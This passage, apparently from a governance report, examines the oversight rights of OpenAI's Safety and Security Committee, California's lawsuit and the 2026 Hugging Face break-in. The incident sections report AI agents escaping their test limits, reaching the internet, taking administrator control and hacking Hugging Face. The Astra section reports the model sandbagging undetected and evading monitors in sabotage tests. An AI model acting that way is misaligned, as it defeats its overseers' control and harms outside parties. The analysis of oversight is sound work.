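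It is less clear whether the company has broken its promise. The memorandum gives no date, and OpenAI could argue that a report on the first year can reasonably come out some weeks after the year ends, as company accounts do. It may also have a legal reason to be cautious, because US securities rules restrict what a company may publish while it prepares to sell shares to the public, and lawyers might want the report's claims about progress to match the listing documents. That could explain a short delay, but it would not excuse publishing no report at all.

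A report delivered on time could still omit the SSC, because paragraph 17 lists no topics and the report is written by the company, which the Foundation is supposed to oversee. Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics. Several are about the SSC, and another covers how the company decides that a director is independent and who sits on the board committees reserved for independent directors.

The group also asked about a commitment in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The SSC or the Foundation's board would need information about rival developers as well as the company to judge whether a project had met that condition, and no published information right clearly covers this.

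If the report never appears, Bonta can raise its absence at a quarterly meeting or go to the San Francisco court. The Foundation could insist on the report sooner and ask for a chapter written by the SSC.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta has already taken OpenAI to that court over a different matter, the Hugging Face break-in. His office was formally investigating the break-in when he served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

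The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and refers to them together as "OpenAI". Bonta alleges that they misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The cover page cites a law against unfair business practices and a law that lets officials seek an order to end a public nuisance, a condition that harms the community at large. It does not cite the charity law behind the memorandum, so the case looks more like an action to protect the public than one to enforce the October 2025 agreement.

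The memorandum does not bar such a case, because paragraph 23 preserves both parties' rights in other litigation. The same court hears disputes under the memorandum, so Bonta could also sue OpenAI there for breaching it.

His allegations about the subpoenas bear most directly on access to information. He accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answering with public material, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". He also writes that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's claims, and companies often dispute a subpoena's scope or redact material for legitimate reasons. Seven weeks is also a short time to produce many technical records. But if his account is accurate, OpenAI's response is hard to reconcile with its promise in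 paragraph 18 to provide timely information about its operations.

The allegations are weaker evidence of what the SSC receives, because a company may tell its own overseers things it withholds from a regulator that is likely to sue it. Bonta's office did learn the number of incidents, though, and a good test of the SSC's access would be whether it knew that number before he did.

Suing the Foundation along with the company complicates the Foundation's position as an overseer. Its best defense might be that the company's managers failed to tell it about earlier warning signs, which would help the Foundation in court but harm the company. If the same lawyers represent both, they could not easily make that argument. The Foundation's directors might also hesitate to ask probing questions in writing, since the state could demand the letters and answers as evidence. On the other hand, the lawsuit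 could force OpenAI to produce the SSC's minutes and briefings, and a settlement or court order could require the company to report every serious incident to the committee.

OpenAI has not given a detailed public reply to the lawsuit, as far as is known. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported on the day of the filing that CyberScoop had asked the company for comment. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so a formal answer was probably not due before mid-December. OpenAI had earlier called the break-in a warning shot. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, it had also written to California's governor in favor of shutdown controls and independent audits. Bonta was not persuaded, and wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (quoted in *California Attorney General gives details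 of lawsuit against OpenAI*, The News International, 2026).

The dispute may make California's regular meetings with OpenAI less useful, because the company's lawyers will worry that anything managers tell Bonta's office could help his case. Jennings is not a plaintiff, so her meetings may now be more candid than California's. Officials elsewhere have to rely on their ordinary investigative powers. By June, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI's record on user safety, data and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). But only California and Delaware negotiated commitments about what the Foundation itself must be able to see.

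## How the rights have been used since October 2025

Little is publicly known about how the Foundation uses its rights. OpenAI has not published the SSC's minutes or a list of its decisions, so most of the evidence comes from court testimony, the company's own accounts of the Hugging Face break-in, and critics who had to work from public documents.

### Kolter's testimony

Zico Kolter gave the most direct evidence when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. In the transcript passage that Not For Private Gain quoted, he recalled two times when the SSC "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He added that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

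Kolter's sworn testimony is good evidence that information about models reaches the committee before release. He described a committee that notices gaps in the evidence and delays its review until the company fills them. His answers also helped OpenAI defend its treatment of the nonprofit, but that alone is a poor reason to doubt them.

However, Kolter didn't identify the models in his published answers, or give the reasons for the delays or their length. It's also unclear from those answers whether either formal request came after the recapitalization. When he testified, the SSC had existed as a committee of outside directors for about 20 months, but the recapitalized company had existed for only six and a half. During that shorter period, in February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High for hacking, a release that deserved close attention. No public evidence connects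 either request with that model.

The dates of the two requests matter because the SSC's approval right only has to match practice before the recapitalization. If both came before October 2025, they would show that the earlier practice was fairly strong, but not that the company has respected the right since.

The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the SSC's authority, or that the SSC has asked only for delays that managers did not much mind. There is no known case of the SSC insisting on something the company opposed, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how the company would respond.

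Kolter's answers also concerned releases, where the company has to wait for the committee. Two months later, the Hugging Face break-in raised the question of what the committee is told when no release is pending.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of escalation

The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools. The table shows how the warnings moved through the company, based on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and its shorter account from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

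| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posted the first request on an improvised message board, although OpenAI meant the agents to work separately | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | Agents used the board and reached the internet without permission | One internal team saw an agent doing these things |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | On-call responders traced it to a hacking test and advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
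| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service | The leaders handling the incident, who were unaware of the message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | Presumably the same leaders |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to check on its own data | OpenAI knew about the attack but not its own part in it |
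| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | The security team, then executive leadership |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | Everyone |

OpenAI connected its agents with the attack almost eight weeks after a team first noticed the message board in late May. That team did not get the news to the leaders who needed it. The on-call responders also identified the board on 27 June, according to the technical report, but the leaders who took charge eight days later did not know about it.

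Two accounts describe how OpenAI discovered its role. According to the California Department of Justice's complaint, OpenAI said it realized it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and an exchange with Hugging Face the next day connected the alert to the attack. The accounts differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and it needed evidence from both companies to work out that its own agents were responsible.

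#### When the SSC found out

OpenAI has given no date for the SSC's first briefing. The committee must have known by 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls and how much they slow research. The word "regularly" is a little odd, since OpenAI had made the connection with Hugging Face only the day before. OpenAI may have been describing a plan, or the briefings may have begun with the earlier outage.

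The committee probably did not know about the warnings in May and June. If the company's board had discussed them, Kolter should have received the papers, and the SSC members who are also company directors would have heard about them directly. But the leaders handling the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board, so they could not have reported it to either board. The Foundation's information rights are of little use against this kind of failure, because they only give the Foundation access to what the company's managers know.

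By the evening of 5 July, managers knew that agents had taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's own services, which is a serious safety event even without the message board. They made some repairs and resumed the tests two days later. On a broad reading of paragraph 9, the restart needed the SSC's approval, but there is no public sign that anyone asked for it.

If the company had been required to tell the SSC within a day whenever a model compromised its systems, the committee could have questioned the restart. It might have accepted the repairs as sufficient, as management did. But an outsider might also have asked what the agents had been doing before the outage, and someone at the company could have answered.

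#### What the SSC's oversight involved

An OpenAI spokesperson promised a thorough review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (SSC), Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the investigation was still going on. On 28 July, OpenAI added that it would go over the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group.

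The technical report gives only a general account of what the SSC did. It describes the investigation and repairs as "subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes", and explains what the SSC is. The teams handling the response reported regularly to executive leadership. The shorter account published the same day does not mention the SSC.

The committee therefore received briefings, and the company intended to show it the findings. The committee may have done much more, such as interviewing the responders who advised against stopping the test or asking for changes to the report, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

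It is also unclear whether the SSC had its own expert help. The security firm CrowdStrike checked the main findings, but it was assisting the company's outside lawyers. Although this arrangement is common after a security incident, a committee reviewing managers' mistakes would ideally have at least one investigator who worked for it. The SSC could also read an independent report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, but that report was about the agents' behavior, so it would have been less useful for finding out why warnings did not reach senior people.

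OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. It limited the technical report to technical lessons and continued a separate review of how it responds to such incidents. That review should matter more to the SSC, but OpenAI does not appear to have published its results.

The company announced new escalation rules that will define which kinds of model behavior staff must report upward, which teams must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June might well have stopped the test if the alert had counted as one of the most severe.

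The published rules do not require anyone to tell the SSC about an incident, though the full response plan may. If it does not, the committee will still depend on executives to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report, and in July those executives were among the last to understand what was happening.

### The SSC and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was preparing to release Astra while it investigated the break-in. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after the break-in.

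OpenAI presented all of this as the company's own decision. If the SSC had ordered any of the delays, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, since that would have shown the public that the Foundation's oversight was working. Its silence suggests that management made the decisions, although the committee may have encouraged or approved them.

The SSC's part in the release is also unclear. Neither OpenAI's statement of 1 September nor the safety overview it published on release day mentions the committee. OpenAI had announced the SSC's review of o1 in 2024, so it would have been natural to announce any review of the first model it rated Critical.

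Even so, the SSC probably reviewed Astra, since Kolter described a final review as a normal step. It is unclear how much the committee saw. Two of OpenAI's disclosures show why a short summary would not have been enough.

In its 1 September statement, OpenAI wrote that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. The technical report is consistent with this, but it adds that on 19 July, agents running on another model from Astra's family gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Astra might never have done the same, because the two models had different final training, which shapes much of a model's behavior. Still, an SSC member who had read only the September statement would not have known to ask about the other model.

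The other disclosure is about how easily people can monitor Astra. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when given very hard or impossible hacking tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior.

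However, the release-day overview also reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. It could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks set by testers. OpenAI pointed out that these results came largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. This is somewhat reassuring, but good test results are harder to trust when a model can hide bad behavior.

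The SSC needed to consider both sets of results together before the release. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for three dangerous abilities, and being hard to monitor is not one of them, so this was an occasion for the committee to use its power to demand more than the thresholds require. The public learned of the problem on the day Astra came out. OpenAI has not disclosed when the committee learned of it or whether the committee asked for anything in response. Christiano, who would have been well placed to question the tests, joined the committee six days after the release.

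### The September compliance review

Not For Private Gain completed its review of the restructuring agreements shortly before Astra's release. It rated 20 commitments and found OpenAI compliant with five, presumably compliant with eight, partially compliant with one and potentially noncompliant with three. It rated one other as uncertain and two as not yet due.

The table gives the ratings for the commitments that most affect what the Foundation and the attorneys general can learn, with paragraph numbers from the California memorandum.

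| Commitment | Rating in September 2026 | Basis for the rating | Known developments by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSC oversight and approval right (paragraph 9) | Presumed compliant | The SSC is still a committee of the Foundation's board | None |
| SSC chair's observer seat (paragraph 10) | Presumed compliant | Kolter is still the chair | None |
| SSC power to halt a release (paragraph 11) | Compliant | Kolter's testimony | OpenAI released Astra without describing the SSC's role |
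| Staff and resources (paragraph 13) | Potentially noncompliant | No known oversight staff and no chief executive | Recruitment for charitable work |
| Second Foundation-only director (paragraph 14) | To be determined | No appointment yet | Christiano joined |
| Annual public report (paragraph 17) | To be determined | No report yet | Still no known report |
| Meetings with the attorneys general (paragraph 18) | Presumed compliant | No public information about them | California sued OpenAI |

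"Presumed compliant" means only that the group found no sign of a breach. It had almost nothing to examine for the approval right and the observer seat, and nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that Kolter gets every document he is entitled to.

The stronger rating for paragraph 11 is somewhat generous, because Kolter's testimony does not establish when the two delays happened or whether the committee could stop a release the company badly wanted.

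The group may have been too harsh in judging OpenAI's compliance with the mission-only rule in paragraph 8. It rated the company potentially noncompliant, largely because of the Hugging Face incident. The incident shows poor safety practice, because OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring its models' reasoning, yet its monitors did not run on the tests in question. But people who care only about the mission can also make bad mistakes. To show a breach of paragraph 8, the group would need evidence that directors had put profit ahead of safety, and it had no access to their discussions.

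Five people from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the review. They opposed the restructuring and still call it "a major loss for the public", so they are not neutral. They also want OpenAI to disclose more, which gives them a reason to treat secrecy as a warning sign. But they called it encouraging that the SSC had been able to use its powers, and they gave the company the benefit of the doubt on most commitments.

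OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the review, but within days it announced Christiano's appointment, which dealt with one of the group's complaints. There is no evidence that the review prompted the appointment, and the October deadline was approaching anyway.

### Three dismissals and the route to the committee

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

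The researchers dispute this account. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter written the week after they lost their jobs, denied leaking information to the press about Astra's design. They also answered separate allegations against each of them:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He maintained that he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on working with outsiders while the company was still developing them.
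- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. By his account, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for its removal, which the IT department failed to carry out. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported this to the executive within minutes.

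The public cannot judge who is right, because OpenAI has not released its investigation. The two accounts may agree on many of the facts. Korbak, for instance, does not deny communicating closely with METR, but argues that doing so was his job.

The dismissals affect the SSC's access to information whichever account is correct. Korbak had studied why Astra-class models became harder to monitor, Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases, and Balesni had evaluated models for alignment and worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The committee would have had good reason to question all three. The researchers also worried that their colleagues would be afraid to speak openly. If they are, the SSC might learn less from the remaining staff as well.

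The letter also provides some evidence on whether staff can reach the committee. It was addressed to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council, and apparently sent by email. Balesni also described discussing his work with board members and senior executives, so researchers have at least some contact with directors. The letter doesn't identify those directors or indicate whether they sit on the SSC.

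That contact seems to have been informal. OpenAI has promised the SSC regular meetings with the safety and security teams, but it has published no procedure for employees to take a concern or document to the committee without going through a manager. The dismissals make this omission more serious. The researchers reported rumors that the allegations included sharing a board-level memo, and said nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them. An employee who heard such a rumor might reasonably hesitate to send a confidential file to a Foundation director, even one whose job is to oversee safety.

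OpenAI could fix this fairly easily. The company could state in writing that giving information to the SSC never breaches company confidentiality rules, and the Foundation could publish an address for reports.

As far as is known, the SSC has not publicly answered the letter. It could ask to see the company's investigation, and if management refused, the members who are also company directors could demand the file under section 220(d). A private review would help the committee decide whether the dismissals were justified, but it could reassure employees only if they were told the result.

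### Outside assessors

The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR or to limit what outside assessors could see. They urged the company to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees.

OpenAI kept working with METR. On 16 November, the day California sued over the break-in, OpenAI announced a pilot program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will independently evaluate OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The arrangements include a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises and protocols for talking to employees, resolving disputes and publishing results.

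Assessors inside the company could become the SSC's best source of evidence not prepared by management. They can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a briefing, and employees may be more willing to talk to them than to write to a director. But the company set up the program, and the assessors do not work for the Foundation. The SSC would benefit most if the assessors sent it their full findings before a release, including any that the company disputed.
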